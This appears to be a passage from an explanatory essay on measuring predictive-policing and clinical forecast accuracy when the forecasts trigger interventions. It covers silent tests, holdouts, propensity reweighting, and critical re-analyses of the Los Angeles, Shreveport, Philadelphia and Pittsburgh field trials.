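| Earlier policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat those at low risk | Benefit | Harm |
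| Treat everybody | Treat only those at low risk | Harm | Benefit |

New police patrols in dangerous cells belong in the first row of the table. In the invented city, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.58 when the patrols start, which is a sign of success. The table holds only when the model separates two groups, the mix of groups stays the same, and the earlier policy treated everybody or nobody. It also requires correct outcome records. If patrols had no effect on burglary but led police to record twice the share of burglaries in flagged cells, the AUC would rise, and an analyst relying on the first row would wrongly conclude that the patrols had caused burglaries.

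Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood, from anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Later improvements in ECMO go unnoticed because these patients never receive it. Similarly, a wildlife service that withdrew rangers from the parts of a park with the worst poaching forecasts could make those forecasts come true.

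Calibration is no safer as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the historical data and stays calibrated after deployment, then for every group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice, which helps to distinguish the two cases. Patrol logs can do the same for police. If, according to the logs, officers went where the forecast sent them and the forecast still fits the records as well as before, the patrols may have had no effect, or they may have halved burglary and doubled the share of it that gets recorded, as in the cells with 12 records a week.

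## Measuring accuracy on forecasts nobody acted on

To check the 30% forecast in the invented city, analysts need records from flagged cells where officers did not respond to the flag. A force can collect these records by testing the forecasts in secret before adopting them, withholding the forecasts on randomly chosen days, or leaving a random share of flagged cells without their patrols. A force that did none of this can try to reweight its old data, which works only if some flagged cells happened to go without a patrol.

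Under all of these methods, officers still answer emergency calls and drive their usual routes, so analysts measure the risk under ordinary policing, without the extra patrols that a forecast brings. Similarly, in medicine, *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) defines a patient's risk as the risk under typical care when no model guides the treatment.

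### Silent tests before deployment

A silent test before launch costs nobody a patrol, because no patrols depend on the forecasts yet. The force needs live data and has to put off the launch, and it must keep the forecasts from its officers. (Some AI safety researchers have proposed scoring AI forecasters in the same way, only on predictions that nobody has read.)

Live data can also expose faults unrelated to feedback. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants have a kidney swollen by a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the developers ran it silently on new patients. They traced the failure to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets. Hospitals still have no common method for such tests, according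 to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which describes a review that found huge variation in how the tests are run.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports silent tests in England and Los Angeles that compared crime forecasts by police analysts with those of an algorithm adapted from earthquake modeling. Lum and Isaac later used the same algorithm in a simulation of Oakland. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of those five had co-founded the company.

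The English test covered 58 days in early 2013 in the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions of the Kent police. For every 12-hour shift, the algorithm and an analyst each picked 20 boxes per division, 150 meters on a side, which together covered about 0.1% of the land. The analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing boxes, mainly based on where known prolific offenders lived and spent their time. Officers never received either set of boxes.

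| Crimes that fell inside the boxes | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, never deployed | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, never deployed | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Los Angeles Southwest, boxes withheld | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |
| Los Angeles Southwest, boxes patrolled | 38 of 981 (3.9%) | 21 of 936 (2.2%) |

Across both Kent divisions, the algorithm captured 99 of 1,191 crimes and the analyst captured 65. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, and police sent no patrols based on the forecasts that could explain it. Ordinary patrols might explain some of it. If Kent's officers were already watching the homes of known offenders, they would have deterred more crime in the analyst's boxes than in the algorithm's, and the comparison would understate the analyst's accuracy.

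The share of crime captured shows whether the boxes were in the right places, but not whether the stated probabilities were right. To check a figure like 30%, a force also has to save the probabilities and compare them with how often crimes occurred. The result is likely to go out of date as burglary patterns change, and once the patrols have started, the force can't repeat the test without suspending them.

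### Random silent days

A police force that already uses forecasts can withhold them on randomly chosen days. The forecaster has to finish each day's forecast before the random choice is made, so that knowing the result can't influence it. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues had the algorithm and the analyst draw up their maps separately, then randomly chose which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. This was part of a larger field trial of the patrols, but it also produced a silent test, because each day officers didn't receive the other map. Each forecaster's map went unused on 117 days between May 2012 and January 2013.

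On withheld days the algorithm captured 4.7% of crimes and the analyst 2.1%. The gap is about three times its standard error, so this result is fairly solid. (The article gives two p-values for it, 0.0012 in the text and 0.0184 in a table. The published counts agree with the first.)

The algorithm's fall from 4.7% on withheld days to 3.9% on patrolled days may not reflect crime that the patrols prevented, though Mohler and colleagues lean toward that reading. They describe a 17% decline in accuracy, of the kind they expected patrols to cause, and they consider the analyst's nearly flat figure consistent with patrols on that map having little effect.

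The sample is too small to show whether the patrols prevented crime in the boxes. The fall from 46 crimes in 986 to 38 in 981 is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 1.0, so the patrols may have prevented half the crime in the boxes or none of it. The test would have needed about 10,000 crimes under each condition, ten times what it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.8 points.

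On withheld days, officers patrolled the boxes on the rival forecast map. Because 9.1% of the boxes on the two maps overlapped, officers also patrolled some of the algorithm's boxes on those days. This would make any real effect look slightly smaller.

Patrols from earlier days may matter more. On average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days. A box withheld on Tuesday had therefore often been on the officers' map on Monday. If burglars stay away for several days after seeing a patrol, crime counts on silent days understate the untreated risk. Mohler and colleagues assume that each day is independent and cite evidence that a patrol's effect fades within about two hours. But they also suggest that future experiments could randomize by week or put buffer days between conditions. Either change would make a test longer.

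### Holding out some of the flagged places

A force can also withhold the response in some places every week, rather than withholding the whole map on some days. In the invented city, analysts could pick 10 of the 100 flagged cells at random each week and leave them off the patrol list. The burglary rate in those 10 cells estimates what the rate would be across all 100 if none were on the list.

The number of cell-weeks needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a risk p and a 95% margin of error d, it is

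n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With p = 0.30 and d = 0.05, n is about 323 cell-weeks, which takes 32 weeks at ten cells a week. Each missing patrol would have prevented 0.15 burglaries, so the estimate leads to about 48 extra burglaries, or about 40 if the spare officers patrol ordinary cells. Widening the margin to 10 points reduces n to 81, which the force can collect in eight weeks with about 12 extra burglaries. That margin is precise enough to tell a risk of 30% from one of 15%.

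The formula assumes that cell-weeks are independent. A force might prefer to hold each cell out for four consecutive weeks so that the effect of earlier patrols wears off, but four weeks in one cell provide less information than one week in each of four cells. If the correlation between weeks in the same cell is 0.1, the force needs 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many cell-weeks, or about 420.

Holdouts can fail in other ways. Officers who remember last week's map may still patrol a held-out cell. Burglars driven out of patrolled cells may move into the held-out ones, which would make the untreated risk look too high. Analysts also have to draw the held-out cells at random rather than use flagged cells that officers happened to skip, because officers may have skipped them for a reason.

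Much of the theory of holdouts comes from medicine, where developers want clean data for retraining. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, briefly proposed keeping a group of patients whose doctors never see the risk score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large that group should be. If n of N patients are held out, the total cost is

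k<sub>1</sub>n + k<sub>2</sub>(n)(N − n),

where k<sub>1</sub> is the average harm to a patient without a score and k<sub>2</sub>(n) is the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out cases. A larger holdout deprives more people of a score but gives everyone else a better one.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that doctors can make less likely with aspirin. Using partly synthetic data, they estimated that the best holdout for 400,000 pregnancies over five years was 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases can rise steeply when the holdout is too small. An evaluator who only wants to check a forecast needs a much smaller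 holdout than a developer who has to rebuild one, as the 323 cell-weeks show.

The analysis assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as they would if the score did not exist. That assumption can fail if doctors learn how the score behaves and apply its logic to everyone. One remedy is to assign all held-out patients to a separate group of doctors who treat no one else.

Analysts can get more from a holdout if they also use the cases that received the response. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, fit a model to the untreated group and use it to estimate each treated person's chance of the outcome without treatment. They then reweight the treated group to resemble an untreated one, and average the result with that of a second method, which subtracts the estimated treatment effect. They tested this on a hospital trial that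 randomly assigned check-in phone calls among 1,518 discharged patients. Their method needed 200 trial patients to have an 80% chance of showing that a new readmission model beat the old one, while an evaluation using only the untreated group needed over 1,000. The reduction in sample size depends on how good the estimated risks are, and a force with ten held-out cells a week would at first have little data for estimating them.

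Chen and colleagues also give a practical reason to prefer a holdout to a pause. If a hospital stops its phone calls for a month, the team that makes them has nothing to do, whereas a randomly assigned holdout leaves the workload unchanged.

### Reweighting past data

A force that never ran a test may still have records of flagged cells without patrols, perhaps because a car broke down or a shift was short of officers. Scoring the forecasts on unpatrolled cells alone gives a biased answer, because few of those cells are dangerous. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, correct for this by giving more weight to the cases that were least likely to go untreated. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the estimated Brier loss without patrols is

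(1/n) Σ [(1 − A<sub>i</sub>) / (1 − e<sub>i</sub>)] (Y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>)².

For cell i, A<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the cell was patrolled and 0 if not, e<sub>i</sub> is the probability of a patrol given everything that influenced the decision, f<sub>i</sub> is the forecast, and Y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome. Patrolled cells drop out of the sum. An unpatrolled cell that had a 90% chance of a patrol counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar cells that officers patrolled.

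Suppose the invented city holds out 10 of its 100 flagged cells. The average loss over the 910 unpatrolled cells is 0.049, but if nobody patrolled anywhere, the average loss over all cells would be 0.064. The first figure is lower because it leaves out 90 of the 30% cells, which are harder to predict. Counting each held-out cell ten times gives 0.064 on average.

In a holdout, the analysts know that e<sub>i</sub> is 0.9 because they set it. In old data they have to estimate it, and the method then works only if the records include everything that affected both the choice to patrol and the risk of burglary. If a sergeant skipped a flagged cell after hearing that the local burglar was in jail, and nobody wrote that down, the formula gives ten times the weight to an unusually safe cell. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) describes a doubly robust version, which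 adds a model of the loss and is right if either that model or the estimated patrol chances are right. This version can't correct for the sergeant's missing information, because leaving it out would make both wrong.

Every kind of cell must also have had some chance of going without a patrol. If police always patrol flagged cells, e<sub>i</sub> is 1 and the weight is one divided by zero. There are also no unpatrolled flagged cells to weight, so software that drops the undefined terms will return the loss for only the 900 safe cells. More years of data do not help. If officers patrol 99% of flagged cells, the formula works in principle, but in a typical week it uses a single cell to represent 100, and one burglary there moves their estimated risk from 0% to 100%. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) suggests treating such extreme weights as a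 possible sign that the study includes cases whose treatment status was almost certain in advance.

This is the normal situation for forecasts that trigger a response at a cutoff. Chen and colleagues note that hospitals often choose patients for follow-up this way, which rules out simple reweighting. Changing the cutoff partly helps. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% risk, who gets treatment while the cutoff is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. A police force that is short of cars in August may likewise patrol only its top 80 cells and so learn something about the other 20. It still learns nothing about the risk in the top 80 without patrols, where a forecast error would matter most.

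### Sending rangers to look: the PAWS tests

Poaching forecasts are hard to check where rangers don't patrol, because nobody reports snares. If rangers visit only the places with high forecasts, they can't tell whether the low forecasts were right. The developers of PAWS, a system that predicts poaching and plans ranger patrols, therefore had rangers search areas at several levels of predicted risk.

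*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and did not tell the rangers which were predicted to be high, medium or low risk. Any snares found on a first visit were set before the rangers arrived, so the search comes close to measuring the risk without patrols, even though it is itself a patrol. Repeated visits may deter poachers, which would weaken this advantage.

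| Predicted risk | Uganda: cells with poaching | Uganda: km patrolled per cell | Cambodia, first test: cells with poaching | Cambodia, first test: km patrolled per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 5.0 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 2.5 |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2.1 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 2.8 |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2.5 | 0 of 36 (0%) | 2.3 |

In both parks, rangers found poaching in a larger share of the high-risk cells, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But in Uganda they also covered about twice as much ground in each high-risk cell. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rangers' own judgment agreed with the model, but it also gave the rangers a better chance of finding any poaching there. For every 100 kilometers walked in each risk group, they found poaching in about 9 high-risk cells, 10 medium-risk cells and 5 low-risk cells. This comparison is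 slightly biased against the high-risk group, because a cell counts only once however far rangers walk in it. Even so, the Ugandan evidence that the model can separate high from medium risk is quite weak.

The Cambodian test is much better evidence, because effort was nearly equal and the differences were larger. A second test in Cambodia gave similar results, with poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and 2 of 25 medium-risk ones. In Uganda, rangers did not reach all the selected blocks. If they missed the remote ones, the results may not apply to remote blocks.

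An earlier trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park shows why the low-risk areas matter. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that rangers went to two predicted hotspots and found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of past months. Xu and colleagues call that trial inconclusive because it had no control group. In a later eight-month test in the same park, rangers went to 27 areas forecast to be either high-risk or low-risk and found ten times as many snares per kilometer in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones.

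### Is it wrong to withhold a patrol?

In a holdout, the police believe a street is dangerous and have an officer to send, but a random draw keeps them from sending one. The data this produces is little comfort to a family burgled there that week. Mohler and colleagues ruled out a comparison with no policing at all on practical and ethical grounds. A holdout takes away much less, because officers still respond to calls, but in the invented city it would lead to 48 extra burglaries.

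Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no holdout also harms people, because errors from retraining on treated cases affect the whole population instead of a small group. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable.

Chislett and colleagues show how much the case for a holdout depends on the harm it could cause. They consider a holdout defensible for a Scottish model that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year, because the doctor has plenty of other information and time to act. They reject one for a hospital model that checks for sepsis every 15 minutes, where a missed alert could kill a patient. By the same reasoning, a holdout is much easier to defend for forecasts of garage break-ins than of shootings.

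Consent does not solve the problem. Volunteers are rarely typical, so Chislett and colleagues expect a volunteer holdout to give a biased model. Police also can't tell residents which cells are held out this week, because burglars would find out too, but they can announce that the program exists and how long it will last.

In policing, the best justification for withholding patrols at random is that there are too few officers to patrol every flagged cell. Suppose a city has officers for only 90 of its 100 flagged cells. Ten cells will go without a patrol anyway, so choosing them by lottery leaves no additional cell unprotected. If the forecasts differ between cells, the lottery will sometimes pass over one that the force would have ranked near the top. The harm is then the difference between the crime a patrol would have prevented there and the crime it prevented in the cell chosen instead.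 The force can limit this harm by holding the lottery only among cells near the cutoff, but then it learns only about those cells.

Redrawing the holdout every week would be fairer, because each flagged cell would go without a patrol for about three of the 32 weeks. No neighborhood would bear the whole burden, but the total would still be 48 burglaries. Residents may also disagree about what they lose without patrols, since patrols bring stops and arrests as well as protection.

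For burglary, a short rotating holdout with a fixed end date seems justified, particularly when a system is new and nobody knows whether the patrols work. Chislett and colleagues note that this uncertainty, which doctors usually require before they randomize patients, disappears once a system has been shown to work. For forecasts of lethal violence, a force should run its silent test before launch, when the test doesn't take protection away from anyone.

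## Running a randomized trial of forecast-directed patrols

The holdout in the invented city is already a small trial. Because the held-out cells were chosen at random, the difference between their burglary rate (30%) and that of the patrolled cells (15%) estimates how much burglary a patrol prevents. But it doesn't measure whether the forecast helped, because officers might have patrolled most of the same cells without it.

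### What to randomize and what to compare

To test the forecast itself, the force has to compare it with another way of choosing places, using the same number of patrols for both. This takes a much longer trial than comparing forecast-directed patrols with no extra patrols. Suppose the force draws lots each week to decide how it will patrol. The city expects 75 burglaries a week with no extra patrols, 62.5 when officers choose places from memory and a wall map, and 60 when patrols follow the forecast. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between no extra patrols and forecast-directed patrols, the trial needs about five weeks under each condition. For the same chance of detecting the difference between the officers' choices and the forecast, it needs about 140 weeks under each condition, or more than five years in all.

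The force also has to decide whether the lottery assigns cells, districts or days. A city has many cells, but burglars who leave a patrolled cell may go to an unpatrolled one next door. Districts are large enough to contain most of that movement, but a city has few of them and they differ greatly. If the lottery assigns days, the same officers work the same streets under both conditions, but one day's patrol may still deter burglars the next day.

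| Trial | Random unit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | 510 days in three police divisions | Algorithm's map against an analyst's map |
| Shreveport, 2012 | 6 districts | Forecast map against a map of recent crimes |
| Philadelphia, 2015–16 | 20 districts | Three responses to a forecast against usual policing |
| Pittsburgh, 2017–18 | Halves of six police zones, alternating weekly | Patrols at forecast hot spots against usual policing |

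The first two trials provide evidence on whether a forecast directs patrols better than existing practice does. In Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, a fall in crime might be due entirely to the patrols rather than the forecast, since a police car might reduce crime as much at places chosen from a wall map.

### How the Los Angeles trial worked

The Los Angeles algorithm was the earthquake-style model that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records. Nobody can observe which crimes are "aftershocks" of earlier ones, so the software estimates this iteratively. If its current estimates for a box are a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day and an additional 0.01 from yesterday's burglary, it counts a new burglary there as two-thirds background and one-third aftershock.

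The software splits every crime of the past 365 days in this way, then uses the shares to recalculate the background rates, the average number of aftershocks per crime and the rate of fading. It repeats both steps with the new figures until they stop changing much, a method called expectation-maximization. The model has no term for patrols, so if police interrupt a chain of burglaries, the software treats the chain as having died out by itself.

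The software ran at four each morning and mapped the 20 highest-ranked boxes. Mohler and colleagues tested these maps in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions against maps from analysts who spent one and a half to two hours a day studying recent crimes. A random draw decided each day which map officers used, as in the Southwest silent test. The maps looked identical except for the boxes' positions, and neither officers nor commanders knew whether the software or an analyst had chosen them, so nobody could work harder for a favored method. Commanders told officers to use their free time to "get in the box" and let them choose their own tactics.

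### Where the 7.4% comes from

The trial's best-known result is that patrols following the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure from a regression,

Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + βX<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>,

where Y<sub>ij</sub> is the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on day i in division j, X<sub>ij</sub> is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, and μ<sub>j</sub> is the division's expected daily crime with no time in the boxes. On algorithm days the slope β was −0.000978 crimes per minute, with a standard error of 0.00043. At the average patrol time, this implies 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have 58.2, or 7.4%.

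But the random draw determined only which map officers received. How long they spent in the boxes depended on how much free time they had, and they have less of it on days with more crime. Mohler and colleagues suggest that new calls for service determined how long officers could stay in a box. A negative slope could therefore appear even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Even a small effect of crime on patrol time could produce slopes like the published ones. Suppose that patrols have no effect on crime, that each additional crime keeps officers out of the boxes for a total of 15 minutes, and that daily crimes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. Patrol time had a standard deviation of 430 minutes on algorithm days and 376 on analyst days. The regression would then give slopes of about −0.0007 for the algorithm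 and −0.0009 for the analysts, each within one standard error of the published slope. This doesn't prove that the effect is spurious, but the regression can't show whether patrols reduced crime or crime reduced patrol time. It also doesn't control for the date. Patrol time rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, so a seasonal fall in crime there would also have produced a negative slope.

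The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. On algorithm days, the boxes contained 4.2% of the crime in the three divisions. If patrols had prevented 7.4% of all crime, all of it inside the boxes, the boxes would have contained about 11% of crime without patrols. In the silent test in Southwest, the boxes contained 4.7%. So either the patrols prevented a lot of crime outside the boxes or the estimate is too high. Mohler and colleagues describe how patrols could prevent crime outside the boxes, if an offender who sees an officer then avoids committing crimes for several hours, but they did not measure this effect.

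The evidence that the algorithm's patrols worked better than the analysts' is even weaker. The slope on analyst days was −0.000466 (standard error 0.00051), and it differed from the algorithm's slope by 0.00051 (standard error 0.00067). A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Mohler and colleagues stress that only the algorithm's slope is statistically significant, but that does not show that the two slopes differ.

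### The comparison that the lottery made possible

A better test compares all the days assigned to one map with all the days assigned to the other, regardless of patrol minutes. Trial analysts call this an intention-to-treat comparison. Mohler and colleagues don't report one, but their tables contain the counts needed to calculate it.

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
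|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 (346 in 62 days) | 5.60 (347 in 62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 (611 in 70 days) | 8.93 (732 in 82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.38 (981 in 117 days) | 8.43 (986 in 117 days) |

Across the divisions combined, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. If the counts are Poisson, the 95% interval runs from 7% lower to 5% higher. Officers also spent longer in the algorithm's boxes, averaging 617 minutes a day against 552, which would slightly favor the algorithm.

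If the two slopes were the true effects of patrolling, algorithm days should have had about 4% less crime than analyst days, a difference well inside the interval. The randomized comparison is therefore consistent with the regression but provides almost no support for it. Several authors held stock in PredPol, which is another reason to rely on the randomized comparison. The trial also had no days without directed patrols, so its 7.4% fall "compared with no patrol" comes from extending the regression line to zero patrol minutes.

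### Shreveport: six districts and two kinds of map

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a seven-month trial in 2012, which Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated in a 2014 RAND report. Three districts received maps that marked blocks with at least a 40% forecast chance of a property crime in the next month. Three others received ordinary maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups had overtime money for special operations, so in principle only the maps differed.

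Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per forecast district and 24 per control district. The difference of 16 was not statistically significant, and with so few districts it hardly could have been. The random draw had only 12 possible outcomes, because it chose two of four high-crime districts and one of two others. Even if the actual assignment had given the most favorable result of the 12, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 12, or 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Analysts can get smaller p-values by counting each month separately, but only by assuming that the months in one district provide independent evidence.

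The trial also didn't keep patrols equal across districts or over time. The commanders were supposed to agree on tactics at monthly meetings, which never took place. Two forecast districts under one commander together used 4,062 officer hours, while the third used 1,172, and its officers targeted truancy and drugs. Monthly hours fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, RAND found a statistically significant 35% fall in crime in the two districts with more patrol hours, relative to their controls. But RAND analyzed those months and districts separately only after seeing how the effort had varied, and it warns that such analyses can't establish a cause.

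The maps may also have differed too little to matter. The forecast hot spots barely changed from month to month, and RAND's observers heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were. This trial is therefore weak evidence about forecasts in general, but it does show that a force can adopt a forecast and still send its officers to mostly the same places.

### Philadelphia: one forecast and three responses

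*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of different police responses to crime forecasts. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Software called HunchLab picked three cells, each 500 feet on a side, in every district for one eight-hour shift a day. In one group, officers heard about the cells at roll call. A second group also sent a marked car to patrol them, and a third sent an unmarked car instead. The control districts had no access to the forecasts. The researchers studied property crime for three months in the summer of 2015, then drew new groups and studied violent crime for three months the following winter.

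| Response | Property crime relative to control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call briefing only | 1.11 | 0.43 to 2.75 |
| Briefing and marked car | 0.69 | 0.27 to 1.78 |
| Briefing and unmarked car | 1.13 | 0.43 to 2.84 |

Marked cars are the only response with a promising estimate, a 31% reduction in property crime, but the interval extends from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. The control areas had 68 property crimes during these shifts over the whole summer, so a 31% reduction is about 21 crimes. In the winter phase, violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars than in the control districts. Chance could easily have produced either difference. The property crime result is worth following up but is not robust, although Ratcliffe and colleagues count it among "the first positive robust empirical findings" on the subject.

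The researchers also had to enlarge the area they measured to include the cells around each forecast cell. Observers who rode with the officers had seen that a car could not stay inside a block-sized cell, especially in a city with many one-way streets. Some officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognize the unmarked cars. HunchLab had a harder task than usual in the trial because it had to select three cells even in quiet districts. It also varied its selections slightly at random, because officers in another city had been bored by returning to the same places.

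### Pittsburgh: hot spots that alternate by week

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, used a crossover design, in which each area serves as its own control. They split each of Pittsburgh's six police zones into halves with similar amounts of violent crime and randomly chose which half would be treated first. They gave police the forecast hot spots for one half and withheld those for the other, switching halves every week for a year. At any time, 36 cells were under treatment, about 0.5% of the city. Officers made 12.9 patrols a week to each hot spot they were given and 1.9 to each one withheld.

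The hot spots had 95 serious violent crimes in their control weeks and 71 in their treatment weeks, a reduction of 25.3%. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report this as clearly significant. Using a regression, they estimate a reduction of 0.0128 crimes per cell per week, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.017.

That interval is much too narrow. The difference between two Poisson counts of 95 and 71 is 24, with a standard error of about 13, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a 45% reduction to a 2% increase. The standard deviations that Fitzpatrick and colleagues publish for the hot spots give almost the same standard error, about three times the regression's. This is probably because an ordinary regression assumes that counts vary equally in every cell. Most of the 361,719 cell-weeks came from quiet cells where the count was nearly always zero, so the regression underestimated the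 noise in the hot spots.

Even so, this is the best evidence of the four that patrols at forecast locations prevent crime, because the design was sound and the patrols actually differed. It is weaker evidence for sophisticated forecasting. Half of the hot spots came from a 12-month average of past crimes, which had identified the most dangerous cells in historical data better than nine more complicated methods. The other half came from a neural network intended to catch brief increases in crime. Crime in those cells fell from 15 to 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

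Fitzpatrick and colleagues also conclude that foot patrols worked and car patrols did not. Officers chose how to patrol, so this result has some of the same weakness as the Los Angeles regression. To check whether officers favored dangerous cells, the researchers compared the number of patrols a cell got in treatment weeks with its violent crime in control weeks, and found no correlation. But a violent week in one zone may still have left its officers less time to walk. Assigning foot and car patrols at random would remove this possible source of bias.

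### How many days and crimes a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For Poisson counts, the number of days needed under each condition for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ<sub>0</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>) / (λ<sub>0</sub> − λ<sub>1</sub>)²,

where λ<sub>0</sub> and λ<sub>1</sub> are the expected crimes per day under the two conditions. A Los Angeles division with 8.3 crimes a day would have 7.69 after a 7.4% reduction. The formula gives about 330 days per condition, and if the variance is one and a half times the mean, as it may well be for crime, the trial needs about 500.

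The Los Angeles trial used one map on 249 days and the other on 261. That would have been slightly too few days even to compare the algorithm with no directed patrols, and comparing the two maps was harder. If the published slopes were right, the maps would lead to about 7.7 and 8.05 crimes a day. Detecting that difference takes over 1,000 days with each map, and the trial had less than a 30% chance of finding it.

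The same formula shows that the number of crimes matters more than the number of days. The comparison group needs about 2,760 crimes to detect a 7.4% reduction, 220 to detect 25% and 30 to detect 60%. Pittsburgh's control hot spots had 95 crimes, too few to detect a 25% reduction.

A small trial can also overestimate the effect of patrols. With 95 crimes in the control weeks, the Pittsburgh result would have been statistically significant only if the treatment weeks had 69 or fewer, a reduction of at least 27%. If patrols prevent 10% of violent crime, any significant reduction in a trial of that size would be at least 2.7 times the true effect.

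### Why small forecast cells make it worse

The software's selling point is that it can pick out a single block for a single shift. But very little crime happens in eight hours on even a dangerous block. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, examined how such low crime counts affected the Philadelphia trial, which had to pause while the police prepared for a visit by Pope Francis.

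The researchers looked only at the forecast cells, not the surrounding area. In the marked-car districts, at least one property crime occurred in these cells on 1.3% of days, compared with 3.3% in the control districts. That is a 60% reduction, far more than police hope for from most programs. But *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025) reports that each condition had only 450 district-days, so the percentages represent 6 district-days and 15 district-days.

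Taylor and Ratcliffe then calculated the statistical power of the trial and of several hypothetical ones, assuming that marked cars reduce crime by 60%. They used a standard formula and a simulation that drew on the trial's daily records.

| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run, with 5 districts per condition for 90 days | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Twice as long | 0.14 | 0.24 |
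| 15 marked-car districts and 5 control districts | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 23 districts per condition | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Patrol areas 5 times as large | 0.36 | over 0.99 |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 0.85 | over 0.99 |

Running the Philadelphia trial for twice as long would have added almost no information, because days in the same district resemble each other. If the correlation between them is just 0.05, then 90 days in one district provide as much information as 90/(1 + 89 × 0.05), or about 17, independent days. Doubling the trial to 180 days raises that only to about 18. Adding districts would help more, but Philadelphia doesn't have the 46 needed.

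Enlarging the patrol areas increases statistical power the most because larger areas contain more crime. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge that their calculation favors larger areas. It assumes that an area 15 times as large has a crime on 15 times as many days, even though the software had already picked the worst cells. It also assumes that one car is as effective across the whole area as it was in three small cells. They point out that the largest areas would still have adequate power if the reduction were only 12%. But a trial of larger areas no longer tests whether the software can pick the right block, which is its main difference from an ordinary hot-spot map. It also exposes more residents to police attention.

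### What a null result can rule out

How much a statistically insignificant result rules out depends on the width of its interval, though such results are often reported as "no effect". The Los Angeles counts make it unlikely that the algorithm's maps reduced crime by more than 7% relative to the analysts' maps, which is useful to a police chief whose vendor promises 20%, but they don't rule out a 3% advantage. The Philadelphia interval rules out hardly anything a police force would have expected, since it is consistent even with a marked car cutting property crime in half.

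According to Taylor and Ratcliffe, RAND calculated that the Shreveport trial could detect a fall in crime only if it was at least 30%. The null result is therefore some evidence against a very large advantage for the forecast maps over conventional ones. Both groups patrolled hot spots, so the result is not evidence against that practice.

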